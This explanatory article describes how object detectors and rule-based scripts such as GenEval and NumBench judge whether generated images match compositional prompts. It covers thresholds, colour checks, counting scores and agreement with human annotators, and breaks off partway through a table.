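# Checking generated images with object detectors and evaluation programs

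## Why use an object detector to judge a generated image?

A text-to-image model, or generator, produces an image from a written prompt. Many prompts are compositional, meaning that they combine objects with numbers, colours or positions, and a generator can produce an attractive image that gets one of these wrong. People can check for such mistakes, but this is expensive. Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023) spent about $3,600 on human annotation of 1,200 images for *GENEVAL*, the paper that introduced the widely used GenEval benchmark. Researchers therefore often use a verifier, an automatic procedure that judges an image against its prompt. Some verifiers rely on object detectors, which are vision models that find and label the things in a picture.

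Take the prompt "three apples to the left of a blue bowl". A correct image has to meet several requirements:

- it contains apples;
- there are exactly three of them;
- it contains a bowl;
- the bowl is blue;
- the apples are to the left of the bowl.

Even this short list involves some decisions. "Left" could mean the viewer's left or, for an object with a front, the object's own left. A fourth apple on the right might or might not count as an error. With an explicit rule, whoever writes the test has to decide such points in advance, and everyone else can see what they decided.

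### What FID and CLIPScore leave out

The most widely used measure of generated images cannot address any item on the list. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, to measure how closely a set of generated images resembles a set of real ones. They passed both sets (50,000 images on the generated side) through Inception-v3, a network trained to classify photographs, and recorded the activations of a late layer. For each set they computed the mean and the covariance of those activations, and then the distance between the two corresponding Gaussian distributions:

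d² = ‖m − m_w‖² + Tr(C + C_w − 2(C·C_w)^½)

Here m and C are the mean and covariance for the generated images, and m_w and C_w are those for the real ones. The formula doesn't include the prompts, so matching every generated image with the wrong prompt would leave the FID unchanged. A single image also has no FID, as *M3-Score* (2026), a paper on generated radiology images, points out. Even as a measure of realism, FID is hard to interpret because, as Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Fault in Our Metrics*, it gives the size of a discrepancy but not its source.

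CLIPScore does take the prompt into account. It uses CLIP, a pair of networks that convert an image and a text into vectors of the same length; its developers trained it on 400 million captioned images so that matching pairs would point in similar directions. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, proposed the score as a way to grade image captions, and researchers later turned it around to grade images. With c for the text vector and v for the image vector, it is

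CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

where the factor 2.5 only stretches the usual range of values towards 0 to 1. The score does carry information about content. When Hessel and colleagues paired true captions with copies in which one noun was wrong ("motorcycle" for "bicycle", say), the true caption scored higher in 87.2% of pairs. So an image with no bowl in it would probably lose points. But suppose the apple picture scores 0.7. That could reflect a fourth apple, a green bowl or an odd camera angle, and there is no way to work back from the number to the cause.

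Some mistakes may hardly lower the score. *WeGenBench* (2026) describes images in which two subjects had swapped colours but which still received high CLIPScores, because every object and colour in the prompt appeared somewhere. Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) trace this to geometry in *Is CLIP ideal?*. Working in a simplified world of objects, attributes and relations, they prove that no space of unit vectors compared by cosine similarity can both represent basic image content and tie attributes to the right objects. The same holds for spatial relations and negation. One step of the proof shows that the vector for an image of two objects has to be a sum of the vectors for each object alone. If colours are also added as terms in that sum, a red apple with a blue bowl gets the same vector as a blue apple with a red bowl, and more training data would not change that.

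### What a detector returns

A detector returns a list of the objects it finds, each with a box (the coordinates of a rectangle around the object), a label such as "apple", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Some detectors also return a mask, which marks the pixels that belong to the object.

For the apple prompt, suppose the detector's list has four boxes labeled "apple", with confidences of 0.97, 0.94, 0.88 and 0.35, and one labeled "bowl" at 0.96. The verifier discards any detection that scores below a confidence threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the verifier counts three apples and the image passes the count, but at 0.3 it counts four and the image fails. A low threshold can include objects that aren't in the image and a high one can discard real ones, so the choice of threshold is effectively part of the benchmark.

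The fourth box may also be a duplicate, because many detectors propose several boxes for one object. Non-maximum suppression, the usual way to remove duplicates, keeps the box with the highest confidence, deletes every other box of the same label that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats with the best remaining box. If the 0.35 box lies almost on top of the 0.97 one, this deletes it whatever the confidence threshold. It can also delete the box for a real apple that is half hidden behind another.

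The rest is mostly arithmetic. The verifier counts the apple boxes, looks for a bowl box, and compares the horizontal positions of their centres. The detector doesn't return colours, so to check the bowl's colour, the verifier can crop the bowl and pass the crop to a classifier. The verifier gives a separate yes or no for each requirement, so a rejected image comes with a reason, such as "expected three apples, found four". Anyone who doubts the reason can check it by drawing the boxes on the image.

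Many detectors learned their labels from COCO (Common Objects in Context), a Microsoft dataset of everyday photographs with objects outlined and labelled in 80 classes, including "apple" and "bowl". A closed-vocabulary detector can return only labels from a fixed list like this one. An open-vocabulary detector accepts any word or phrase as a search term. *Visual Programming for Text-to-Image Generation and Evaluation* (Cho, Zala and Bansal, 2023) uses an open-vocabulary detector called Grounding DINO.

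### Measuring agreement with people

A verifier built this way is worth using only if its verdicts match those of people looking at the same images. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of images on which the verifier and people give the same verdict. A poor verifier can score high on this measure when nearly all the images are correct, because a verifier that accepts everything will agree with people nearly all the time.

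Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Write p_o for the observed agreement, and p_e for the agreement to expect if both judges kept their overall pass rates but handed out verdicts at random. Then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

so that 1 means full agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The table gives two invented sets of 100 images, with the same number of mistakes in each.

| | Nearly all images correct | Half the images correct |
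|---|---|---|
| Human and verifier both accept | 95 | 47 |
| Human accepts, verifier rejects (false fail) | 3 | 3 |
| Human rejects, verifier accepts (false pass) | 2 | 2 |
| Human and verifier both reject | 0 | 48 |
| Percentage agreement | 95% | 95% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 95.1% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.02 | 0.90 |

In the left column, the verifier accepted both bad images and rejected three good ones. A verifier that accepted all 100 images would have had 98% agreement and a kappa of zero. Ghosh and colleagues found a similar pattern on GenEval's easiest prompts, which ask for a single object. Agreement with human annotators was 95.3%, and kappa was about 0. When agreement is this high, a kappa near zero mostly means that the test contained too few failures to show whether the detector is useful.

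Neither measure shows whether false passes or false fails are more common. The score gap, which is the automatic pass rate minus the human pass rate on the same images, does show this. In the left column it is 97% minus 98%, or −1 point. The gap is this small despite five wrong verdicts because the false passes and false fails largely cancel.

Often the question is only which of several generators is better, and a rank correlation is the natural measure for that. Kendall's τ counts the pairs of generators that the verifier and the human judges put in the same order, subtracts the pairs they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. Spearman's ρ replaces each score with its rank and correlates the ranks. Both run from −1 to 1, and both can apply to individual images as well as to generators. For example, *SANEval* (2026) reports Spearman correlations no larger than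 0.25 in absolute value between its own image scores and those of another automatic benchmark. Rank correlations ignore the level of the scores, so a verifier that fails an extra 20% of every generator's images would still get a perfect 1.

### From Semantic Object Accuracy to off-the-shelf detectors

The idea of running a detector on generated images is older than today's generators. *Semantic Object Accuracy for Generative Text-to-Image Synthesis* (Hinz, Heinrich and Wermter, 2019) cites several earlier attempts, including one in which a caption mentioning a "hot dog" required the image to contain a dog. The paper's own measure was more careful. For each of COCO's 80 classes, the researchers collected captions that implied an object of that class, generated images from them, and ran YOLOv3, a detector already trained on COCO, to check for the object. The score is the share of images in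 which YOLOv3 detected the object, averaged either over classes or over images.

They also asked 200 people to pick the best of five generators' images for each of 5,000 captions. The class-averaged score ranked the generators in the same order as the human votes, a Kendall's τ of 1. Calculated from the published figures, τ is 0.8 for the image-averaged score, 0.8 for R-precision, an older measure that compares image and caption vectors, and 0.6 for FID. Five generators make only ten pairs, so these differences are weak evidence. Real photographs provide a better argument for the detector. R-precision gave them 68.6, well below the best generator's 91.9, even though nobody would have mistaken the generators' images for photographs. The detector found the expected object in 75% of real photographs and 36% of the best generator's images, averaged over classes.

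Semantic Object Accuracy had two weaknesses that matter for later work. It tested only whether an object was present, so an image with ten apples would count as correct for "three apples". Its detector, YOLOv3, also responded strongly to texture, and Hinz and colleagues show shapeless striped blobs that it labelled as zebras.

Cho, Zala and Bansal (2022) added tests of counting and position in *DALL-Eval*. Their PaintSkills dataset tests three skills (producing an object, producing a given number of it, and placing two objects in a given relation). It uses 15 COCO classes, counts from one to four, and the relations above, below, left and right. They rendered the scenes in a 3D simulator, which let them spread objects, counts and relations evenly so that a generator could not do well by learning which combinations are common. They then trained a separate detector for each skill, starting from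 a DETR model trained on COCO. The detectors' output matched the prompt for 98.0% of the simulator's test images, but for only 2.8% when the same images were shuffled among the prompts.

The generators also had to train on PaintSkills, after which Stable Diffusion v1.4 produced the right object in 96.2% of images, the right number in 37.8% and the right spatial relation in 7.9%. A human expert who judged 50 images per generator and skill ranked the three generators in the same order as the detector did on every skill. But the detector's pass rates on counting were 4 to 10 points below the expert's, and it passed 4% of Stable Diffusion's spatial images while the expert passed 16%. With 50 images each, a single verdict changes these rates by two points, but the detector's counting rate was lower than the expert's for all three generators.

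This training made the detector more dependable, which is why Cho and colleagues said they dropped an earlier test that used generators without the training. But it meant that the scores were for retrained generators, which are not the ones people use. It also ruled out some generators. The team could not run the skill tests on Karlo, a public model, because its developers had not released the training code.

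In 2023, Ghosh and colleagues eliminated both training steps. They used an existing detector trained on COCO, as Hinz and colleagues had done to check whether objects were present, and also used its boxes to check counts and positions. They did not modify the generators. They found that detectors had improved enough by then for these checks to agree strongly with human judgment. Scoring a new generator now required only its images and the prompts used to generate them.

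## How does GenEval turn detections into a pass or a fail?

GenEval consists of 553 prompts and a script that checks the images generated from them. To produce the prompts, Ghosh and colleagues wrote a template for each of six tasks and filled the templates by random sampling.

| Task | Prompts | Example | What the image needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 80 | a photo of a bench | the object |
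| Two object | 99 | a photo of a book and a laptop | both objects |
| Counting | 80 | a photo of four handbags | the exact number, from two to four |
| Colours | 94 | a photo of a red bicycle | the object in that colour |
| Position | 100 | a photo of a dog right of a teddy bear | both objects, in that arrangement |
| Attribute binding | 100 | a photo of a red apple and a blue bowl | both objects, each in its own colour |

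The objects come from COCO's 80 classes, so the detector has a label for every object a prompt can mention. GenEval renamed some ambiguous classes ("mouse" became "computer mouse") and left people out of the two colour tasks. It generated 100 prompts per task and removed duplicates, which left fewer than 100 in some tasks. Because the sampling was random, some prompts describe scenes that hardly anyone would photograph, such as a toothbrush above a bus. The wording can also be odd because the program forms every plural by adding an "s", which gives words such as "benchs" and "sheeps".

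The script doesn't have to interpret this wording. Each prompt comes with a record of what the image should contain, in a standard data format called JSON. For the apple and the bowl, the record would list two objects:

```
{"class": "apple", "count": 1, "color": "red"}
{"class": "bowl", "count": 1, "color": "blue"}
```

The template supplies both the prompt and the record, so the two should always match. A benchmark with free-form prompts would need a person or a language model to write the records, and either could misread a prompt.

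The generator then produces four images per prompt at its default settings, or 2,212 in total. Services such as DALL-E 2 and Midjourney also returned four images per prompt at the time.

### From detections to a score

The detector is Mask2Former, which returns masks as well as boxes. Ghosh and colleagues chose a version trained on COCO from MMDetection, a public collection of models, where it was the best of its kind. They kept the default confidence threshold of 0.3 for every task except counting, where they raised it to 0.9.

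The script looks for each object in the record, and if one is missing, the image fails. If all the objects are there, images for the single-object and two-object tasks pass. The other four tasks have one more check each. For counting, the script compares the number of detections with the number in the record. For position, it compares the centres of the boxes. For the two colour tasks, it sends each object to a separate colour classifier.

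GenEval gives no partial credit. If the prompt asks for a red apple and a blue bowl, an image of a red apple next to a green bowl fails, and so does an image of an empty table. The code that Ghosh and colleagues published does record the difference in a results file, where each image has a line with one field for the verdict and another for the reason if it failed.

These details can also show tendencies in a generator that its score does not. The researchers found that Stable Diffusion v2.1 was much more likely than IF-XL, another generator, to swap the colours of two objects. When IF-XL drew both objects in a position prompt, it tended to put the first one on the left, although the prompts were spread evenly over all four directions.

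For each task, the score is the share of images that pass. The overall score is the plain average of the six task scores:

overall = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅ + s₆) / 6

The tasks have equal weight, so one counting image (out of 320) affects the overall score slightly more than one position image (out of 400). A generator has to gain six percentage points on a single task to raise its overall score by one point, which means about 19 more correct images in counting or 24 in position. Overall scores also moved by one or two points when the researchers changed the random seed, so a one-point lead is very weak evidence that one generator is better than another. In the 2023 results, now only of historical interest, IF-XL came first with 0.61 and minDALL-E last with 0.23.

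### The colour check

To check colours, GenEval uses CLIP, the model behind CLIPScore, in four steps:

1. Crop the image to the object's box.
2. Use the mask to replace everything in the crop except the object with solid grey.
3. Convert the result into a vector with CLIP.
4. Compare this vector with one vector for each of ten colours, and choose the closest.

The ten colours are red, orange, yellow, green, blue, purple, pink, brown, black and white. The vector for a colour is an average over three short texts. For blue and a bowl, these are "a photo of a blue bowl", "a photo of a blue-colored bowl" and "a photo of a blue object". With v for the vector of the processed crop and t_k for the averaged vector of colour k, the predicted colour is

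colour = argmax_k cos(v, t_k)

or, in words, the colour whose vector points most nearly in the same direction as the crop's. The object passes if this is the colour in its record.

The crop and the grey fill ideally leave only one object in the image CLIP receives. This avoids the proven inability of CLIP's vectors to tie colours to the right objects, a problem that arises when an image contains several objects.

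Ghosh and colleagues tested how much each step of this preparation helped, using Cohen's kappa with human annotators as the measure:

| What CLIP receives | Kappa, colours | Kappa, attribute binding |
|---|---|---|
| The whole image | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| Crop only | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Grey background only | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Crop and grey background | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Annotators with each other | 0.55 | 0.65 |

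With the whole image, agreement on attribute binding was no better than chance, probably because CLIP received the same picture for the apple and the bowl and often assigned the same colour to both. Every attribute-binding prompt asks for two different colours, so an image fails when both objects are assigned the same one, regardless of what it shows. Cropping helps, but a rectangular box can easily include part of the neighbouring object. The grey background removes that part, which is probably why it accounts for most of the improvement. With the grey background, cropping adds only 0.02.

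GenEval takes its colours from a set of eleven basic colour terms, leaving out only grey, for two reasons. Grey objects tend to look nearly black or nearly white, which would have made the prompts ambiguous. The grey background could also push CLIP towards grey if it were a possible answer. Without that option, CLIP has to label a grey object as another colour, so a grey bowl might pass as a white one. The human annotators did have grey as an option.

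GenEval also takes the colour CLIP scores highest, however close the scores are, so a tiny change in the image could decide whether a bowl between blue and purple counts as one or the other. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for prompts with negations such as "a non-red cup", adds a margin for close scores. It keeps GenEval's ten colours and grey background but replaces CLIP with SigLIP 2, a newer model that also compares images with texts. A requested colour passes if its score is within 0.5 of the highest, so the bowl could pass as either blue or purple. For a forbidden colour, the same margin makes the test stricter, because a cup that is nearly as red as it is orange doesn't count as "non-red". The researchers fitted the margin on 140 images that people had annotated.

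### One prompt, two images

Suppose a generator produces two images for the prompt "a photo of a red apple and a blue bowl". The first matches the prompt, and the second shows a blue apple and a red bowl. The numbers below are invented, but the steps are GenEval's.

| Step | First image | Second image |
|---|---|---|
| Detections | apple 0.96, bowl 0.93, dining table 0.71, apple 0.14 | apple 0.88, bowl 0.95 |
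| Kept at 0.3 | apple, bowl, dining table | apple, bowl |
| Both objects present? | yes | yes |
| Closest colours for the apple | red 0.27, orange 0.24 | blue 0.26, purple 0.24 |
| Closest colours for the bowl | blue 0.28, purple 0.25 | red 0.27, pink 0.23 |
| Verdict | correct | incorrect |
| Reason | none | apple is blue instead of red, bowl is red instead of blue |

In the first image, the threshold removes the faint second apple, and the script ignores the table because it isn't in the record. The second image also passes the presence check, and would have been correct for "a photo of an apple and a bowl". It fails only because the script checks each colour against a particular object.

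The second column assumes that the detector recognises a blue apple, and a detector trained on photographs might not. If its confidence in the apple fell below 0.3, the image would still correctly fail, but the stated reason would be a missing apple. Anyone using the reasons to study a generator would then count a colour mix-up as a failure to draw the object.

### What the rules leave unchecked

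For the 473 of 553 prompts outside the counting task, the number in the record is only a minimum. Ghosh and colleagues give the example of "a photo of a book and a laptop", for which an image with three books and two laptops counts as correct. This is a mistake if "a book" means exactly one book, as many people would read it, at least in a request for a picture.

The lenient rule avoids some false fails that an upper limit on every prompt would have caused. At a threshold of 0.3, the detector often returns too many boxes when an image contains several objects of the same type, which is why the counting task needed a higher threshold. Elfatairy and colleagues do set an upper limit, using two thresholds to make it workable. An object counts as present if any detection reaches 0.03, but only detections of 0.5 or more count towards the number. They still had to exempt skis, because their detector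 often returned several boxes for what the prompt treats as one object.

GenEval also ignores anything the prompt didn't mention, so an elephant behind the requested bench doesn't affect the result. The script doesn't check whether an object is well formed either, so a bench with a missing leg can pass if the detector still labels it a bench. Every prompt begins with "a photo of", but no rule tests whether the image looks like a photograph.

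### The 2023 human study

Ghosh and colleagues compared the verdicts with human judgment on 1,200 images. They took 400 from Stable Diffusion v2.1, 400 from IF-XL, and 400 from LAION-5B, a large collection of captioned web images. They used CLIP to find the LAION-5B images that most closely matched each prompt. Each set of 400 covered 100 prompts. Five Amazon Mechanical Turk workers annotated each image, for a total of 6,000 annotations.

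The workers first listed all the objects they could recognise. Then they answered questions about the objects in the prompt: how many there were, what colour they were, how realistic they looked and, if there were two kinds, where one was relative to the other. Finally they rated how well the image fitted the prompt on a scale from 1 to 4. Most of these questions correspond to a check in the script.

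GenEval agreed with the annotators 83% of the time, and pairs of annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time. On the 860 images where all five annotators gave the same judgment, GenEval's agreement rose to 91%. This is a good result, but GenEval still disagreed with all five annotators on about 77 of those images, and ambiguity is unlikely to explain those disagreements. The rounded figures imply that agreement on the other 340 images was only about 64%.

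The researchers also compared GenEval with CLIPScore, setting a separate threshold for each task to convert CLIPScore into a pass or a fail. The table shows the CLIPScore version based on ViT-H/14, the CLIP model with the highest overall agreement.

| Task | GenEval | CLIPScore | Annotators with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 95.3% | 98.6% | 99.0% |
| Two object | 79.9% | 82.8% | 87.2% |
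| Counting | 82.3% | 73.4% | 90.1% |
| Colours | 80.8% | 82.7% | 85.4% |
| Position | 82.3% | 68.2% | 79.7% |
| Attribute binding | 79.9% | 73.2% | 85.3% |
| Overall | 83.4% | 79.8% | 87.8% |

CLIPScore did better than GenEval on the three simpler tasks out of six. The paper's main text is more favourable to GenEval, listing only single objects and colours as tasks where CLIPScore was ahead and giving GenEval a 22-point lead on counting. Both statements match the figures for ViT-B/32, an older CLIP model that the researchers also tested. Against ViT-H/14, which they say they used for the comparison, GenEval's lead on counting was 9 points.

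On the two colour tasks, the comparison between GenEval and CLIPScore depends on whether agreement is measured as a percentage or as kappa. On colours, CLIPScore was two points ahead in percentage agreement, but its kappa was 0.23, against 0.45 for GenEval. A high percentage is easy to reach on this task because both generators got most of the images right. On attribute binding, GenEval was almost seven points ahead in percentage agreement, but the kappas were nearly the same, at 0.49 and 0.47.

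That 0.47 is surprisingly high for a score that doesn't measure which object has which colour, probably because many of the bad images were wrong in more obvious ways. A third of the images in the study came from the LAION-5B search, and the web has few photographs of such unusual colour combinations. GenEval's pass rate for the search results on attribute binding was 0.00. Their average CLIPScore over all tasks was also much lower than the generators' (27.8, against about 36 on a scale of 100), so a threshold could reject many of them without matching any colour to an object. A study of only correct images and images with swapped colours would probably have separated the two methods much more clearly.

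The researchers may also not have tuned the thresholds well. One of the other CLIP models agreed with the annotators on only 24% of the position images. Accepting every image or rejecting every image, whichever matched the annotators more often, would have given at least 50%, so the thresholds behind these percentages can't have been the ones that maximise agreement. With different thresholds, CLIPScore might have come closer to GenEval on the harder tasks.

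For all three image sources, GenEval's pass rate was lower than the human annotators', which suggests that false fails were more common than false passes. GenEval passed 50% of the images from Stable Diffusion v2.1, while the annotators accepted 57%. The figures were 61% and 72% for IF-XL, and 35% and 42% for the LAION-5B search. These gaps are approximate, because GenEval's figures cover all 553 prompts and the human ones seem to come from the smaller annotated sample. GenEval and the annotators ranked the three sources in the same order. The gap was widest for the best generator, IF-XL, at 11 points. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports a gap of 17.7 points in the same direction for one much newer generator.

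### Failures the researchers found

Ghosh and colleagues illustrated three situations in which GenEval went wrong. In one, the object has holes, and the detector's mask may include them. Whatever is visible through the holes then stays in the crop when GenEval turns the rest of the background grey. For example, if a blue chair with an open back stands in front of a red wall, the crop that CLIP receives could contain a lot of red. Kamath and colleagues also list this as a weakness of the colour check.

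When several objects of the same type overlap, the detector may merge them into one box. This matters most for counting, where a single merged box is enough to make a correct image fail.

The third involves clip art and other simple drawings. The detector was trained on photographs and is less accurate on images that look very different. It may miss a cartoon apple that a person would easily recognise, and the script then reports that the apple is missing. So an unusual style can lower a generator's score, even though GenEval has no rule about style.

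The GenEval paper also points out that GenEval can count the people in an image but not each person's fingers, because COCO's list of classes includes people but not fingers.

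## How are object counts checked, and what are detectors good at here?

To check a number, a verifier counts the boxes that have the right label and enough confidence. With s_j for the confidence of the j-th apple box and t for the confidence threshold, the count is

count(t) = Σ_j 1[s_j ≥ t]

where 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This is a hard count, because every box adds either one or nothing. The image passes if the count equals the number in the prompt.

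Suppose a generator produces four apples for the prompt "four apples", and the detector returns six apple boxes, with confidences of 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.91, 0.62 and 0.48. The last two boxes are mistakes, because one covers two neighbouring apples and the other covers a reflection in the table. With a confidence threshold of 0.3, all six boxes are counted and the image fails, but raising the threshold to 0.9 leaves only the four correct boxes, so the image passes.

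A high threshold can also cause the opposite error. Suppose another image for the same prompt contains five apples, one half hidden behind the others, and the detector returns the same six confidences. This time the 0.62 box contains a real apple. With a threshold of 0.9, the verifier discards that box, counts four apples, and passes an image with one apple too many.

| Threshold | Count | Image with four apples | Image with five apples |
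|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6 | false fail | fails, as it should |
| 0.5 | 5 | false fail | fails, as it should |
| 0.9 | 4 | passes, as it should | false pass |

The confidences are identical for both images, so no threshold or other rule based only on them can give the right verdict on both. Benchmark designers can only look for the threshold that causes the fewest errors over many images, and they need human counts to find it.

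### GenEval's counting threshold

Ghosh and colleagues used the counts from their human study to choose the detector's threshold. On the counting task, Cohen's kappa between GenEval and the annotators was 0.37 at the default threshold of 0.3 and 0.65 at 0.9. To check that the choice didn't just fit the images used to make it, they ran a five-fold cross-validation, repeatedly choosing the threshold on four fifths of the images and testing it on the remaining fifth. The best value was 0.9 every time, and agreement on the held-out images averaged 82.3%. Non-maximum suppression, the standard way to remove duplicate boxes, didn't raise agreement, possibly because many of the extra boxes covered parts or groups of objects and overlapped the good boxes too little to be removed.

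A strict threshold makes sense for GenEval because it never asks for more than four objects. Each object is usually large and clear, so extra boxes are a bigger risk than missed objects. In a crowded image, missed objects are probably the bigger risk. Annotators also had to count objects that were visible "either fully or partially", so a half-hidden apple counted. A threshold of 0.9 is likely to miss such objects.

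GenEval's 9-point lead over CLIPScore on counting fits other evidence that CLIPScore is poor at numbers. In *Evaluating Numerical Reasoning in Text-to-Image Models*, Kajić, Wiles and colleagues introduced GeckoNum, a benchmark of prompts about numbers and quantities. They took images generated from prompts for one to four objects and used human counts to sort them into correct and incorrect. The correct images had significantly higher CLIPScores than the incorrect ones for only one of the five generators.

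### What a detector's count offers

A detector separates the objects before the verifier counts them, which gives the count two advantages over a similarity score. The verifier can compare it directly with the number in the prompt, and a person can inspect the box around each counted object. A vision-language model that answers "five" doesn't by itself show which five things it counted.

The count also separates images with too many objects from images with too few, which a pass rate doesn't. For simple GeckoNum prompts such as "7 kangaroos", Kajić and colleagues tabulated the number requested against the number people counted in the image. DALL·E 3 was right in 94% of images for prompts with one object, 76% for two, 67% for three and 44% for four, and its mistakes were mostly extra objects. Midjourney v6 also tended to draw too many, but some of its images didn't contain the requested object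 at all. A developer would presumably fix extra objects and missing objects differently. A detector can fill the same kind of table without annotators if its counts are accurate.

Accuracy depends a great deal on the objects. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable* that detectors work best when the objects look alike and human labels are available to train the detector or tune its threshold.

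A verifier should also count each kind of object separately. *NumBench* (Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt for three cats and two dogs that produces five cats and no dogs, so the total is right but both counts are wrong.

### Scoring a wrong count

A benchmark can score a count by exact match, which gives 1 if the count c equals the requested number n and 0 otherwise. It can also give partial credit based on the relative error, |c − n| / n, which is the size of the mistake as a share of the requested number. The score is then 1 minus the relative error, with negative results replaced by 0.

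| Requested | Counted | Exact match | Relative error | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 0% | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 25% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 20 | 19 | 0 | 5% | 0.95 |
| 20 | 16 | 0 | 20% | 0.80 |

Exact match is the natural rule for a picture in a counting exercise, where 19 apples are wrong if the text says 20. For a flock of birds, partial credit is closer to what people would care about. Partial credit ignores the direction of the error, though, so if the text asks for four apples, an image with none gets the same zero as an image with eight.

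A benchmark's score can depend as much on how it combines the verdicts on several images as on how it judges each one. GenEval generates four images per prompt and averages their verdicts. T2ICountBench, the human-judged benchmark in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models Cannot Count, and Prompt Refinement Cannot Help* (Guo, Huo and colleagues, 2025), also uses four images but counts the prompt as a success if any of them is right. Suppose a generator gets the number right in 20% of its images, independently of one another. Averaging gives it 20%, while requiring only one correct image gives it 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%.

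For larger numbers, neither exact match nor relative error shows much about whether a generator responds to the requested number at all. *Same Layout, Different Count* (Yue and Vance, 2026) demonstrates this with two imaginary generators. One roughly follows the requested number but is typically off by a factor of about 1.35 to 1.6. Between 12 and 30 objects, it would be exactly right in only 5–7% of images. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a real generator whose counts hardly respond to the requested number in this range, was exactly right in 4%. Exact match can therefore hardly distinguish a generator that roughly follows the number from one that doesn't respond to it.

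The other imaginary generator draws sixteen objects regardless of the prompt. For requests of 12, 16, 20, 25 and 30 objects, its relative errors are 33%, 0%, 20%, 36% and 47%, averaging 27%. The generator that tries to follow the request averages 25% in its more accurate version and 38% in its less accurate one. A benchmark that used relative error could therefore rank a generator that ignores the requested number above one that tries to match it.

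Yue and Vance propose a test to distinguish generators that ignore the requested number from those that estimate it roughly, two failures that look almost the same under exact match. Image generators of this type start from random noise, and the same noise with the same prompt gives the same image. The researchers keep the noise fixed and change only the number. Among the pairs of images whose counts differ, they calculate how often the larger request produced more objects. A generator that ignores the number should score about 0.5. For requests between 12 and 25, one that estimates roughly would score 0.72 to 0.80. By human counts, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 0.57 and Qwen-Image scored 0.78. These figures come from only 16 types of object and have wide margins of error. The test also requires control over the starting noise, which many commercial services don't offer.

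### NumBench and the soft count

NumBench tests much larger object counts than GenEval. Its 640,000 prompts cover 1,600 categories of objects and every number from 1 to 100. Half the prompts ask for one category and half for two. To rely less on any one detector, Wadhwa and colleagues combine three (OW-DETR, Grounding DINO and OWL-ViT) and calculate two scores from their output.

The simpler score, b-NPS (for "basic Numeric Precision Score"), uses hard counts at a threshold of 0.5. For k requested categories,

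b-NPS = max(0, 1 − (1/k) Σ_i |n̄_i − n_i| / n_i)

where n_i is the number requested of category i and n̄_i is the average of the three detectors' counts. This is the partial-credit rule, averaged over categories. For the five cats and no dogs, with perfect detectors, it gives 1 − ½(2/3 + 1), or 1/6.

A hard count treats a detection with confidence 0.51 as a whole object and ignores one with confidence 0.49. The confidence-weighted version, cw-NPS, is meant to avoid this sharp cutoff by adding up the confidences, so an apple detected with confidence 0.91 adds 0.91 to the count.

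1. Recalibrate each confidence, because detectors differ in how confident they tend to be. The new value is ρ = σ(logit(ρ_raw) / τ), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), σ is its inverse, and τ is a constant for each detector. Wadhwa and colleagues fitted these constants on 5,000 separate images. Grounding DINO's is 1.42, which turns a confidence of 0.95 into 0.89.
2. Set a threshold T(n) that depends on the requested number n. It is 0.7 for n ≤ 3, 0.3 for n ≥ 10, and 0.7 − 0.4(n − 3)/7 in between.
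3. For each detector, add up the recalibrated confidences that reach the threshold. The average over the three detectors is the soft count n̂_i.
4. Put the soft count into the same formula as before:

cw-NPS = max(0, 1 − (1/k) Σ_i |n̂_i − n_i| / n_i)

For the earlier image with four apples, using one detector and no recalibration, the threshold for a request of four is 0.7 − 0.4/7, or about 0.64. Four boxes reach it, and their confidences add up to 3.76. The score is 1 − 0.24/4 = 0.94, even though the image has the four apples requested. A correct image can get a perfect 1 from this rule only if the confidences add up to the requested number. The b-NPS for the same boxes is 0.75, because the box at 0.62 passes the fixed threshold of 0.5 and raises the count to five.

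The image with five apples also gets 0.94, since its confidences are the same. A soft count can also hide an error completely. If the prompt asks for 20 apples and the image has 25, each detected with a confidence of 0.8, the soft count is exactly 20 and the score is 1. Averaging hard counts over several detectors can also hide errors. If three detectors count two, four and six apples, the average is four, which gives a perfect b-NPS for "four apples" even though two of the three detectors are wrong.

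The moving threshold also makes the count depend on the prompt. The table applies the formula to the same six boxes for different requests.

| Number requested | Threshold | Soft count | cw-NPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.70 | 3.76 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 3.76 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 4.38 | 0.88 |
| 7 | 0.47 | 4.86 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 4.86 | 0.49 |

The image is the same in every row, so an independent count would be the same too. But the soft count rises with the number requested, because a larger request lowers the threshold and lets in lower-confidence boxes. Wadhwa and colleagues therefore call cw-NPS "an evaluation score, not an independent count estimator". They lower the threshold for larger requests because detectors are less confident about small, crowded objects, and a fixed threshold would miss many of them. This can make undercounts look smaller than they are, so they don't use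 the score to judge whether generators draw too few objects or too many.

The two scores nevertheless lead to similar conclusions. On single-category prompts, the cw-NPS of CountGen, a method designed to produce exact numbers of objects, fell from 0.69 for 1 to 25 objects to 0.13 for 76 to 100. Its b-NPS fell from 0.72 to 0.16, so weighting by confidence does not by itself explain the decline. But both scores use the same detections, so any object that all three detectors miss is left out of both.

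### Where counting stops being reliable

Wadhwa and colleagues had three annotators count the objects in 14,400 images, 1,600 from each of nine generators and methods. They measured agreement among the annotators with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges. They also measured the correlation between the detectors and the annotators.

| Objects requested | Fleiss' kappa among annotators | Correlation between detectors and annotators |
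|---|---|---|
| 1–25 | 0.82 | above 0.80 |
| 26–50 | 0.58 | above 0.80 |
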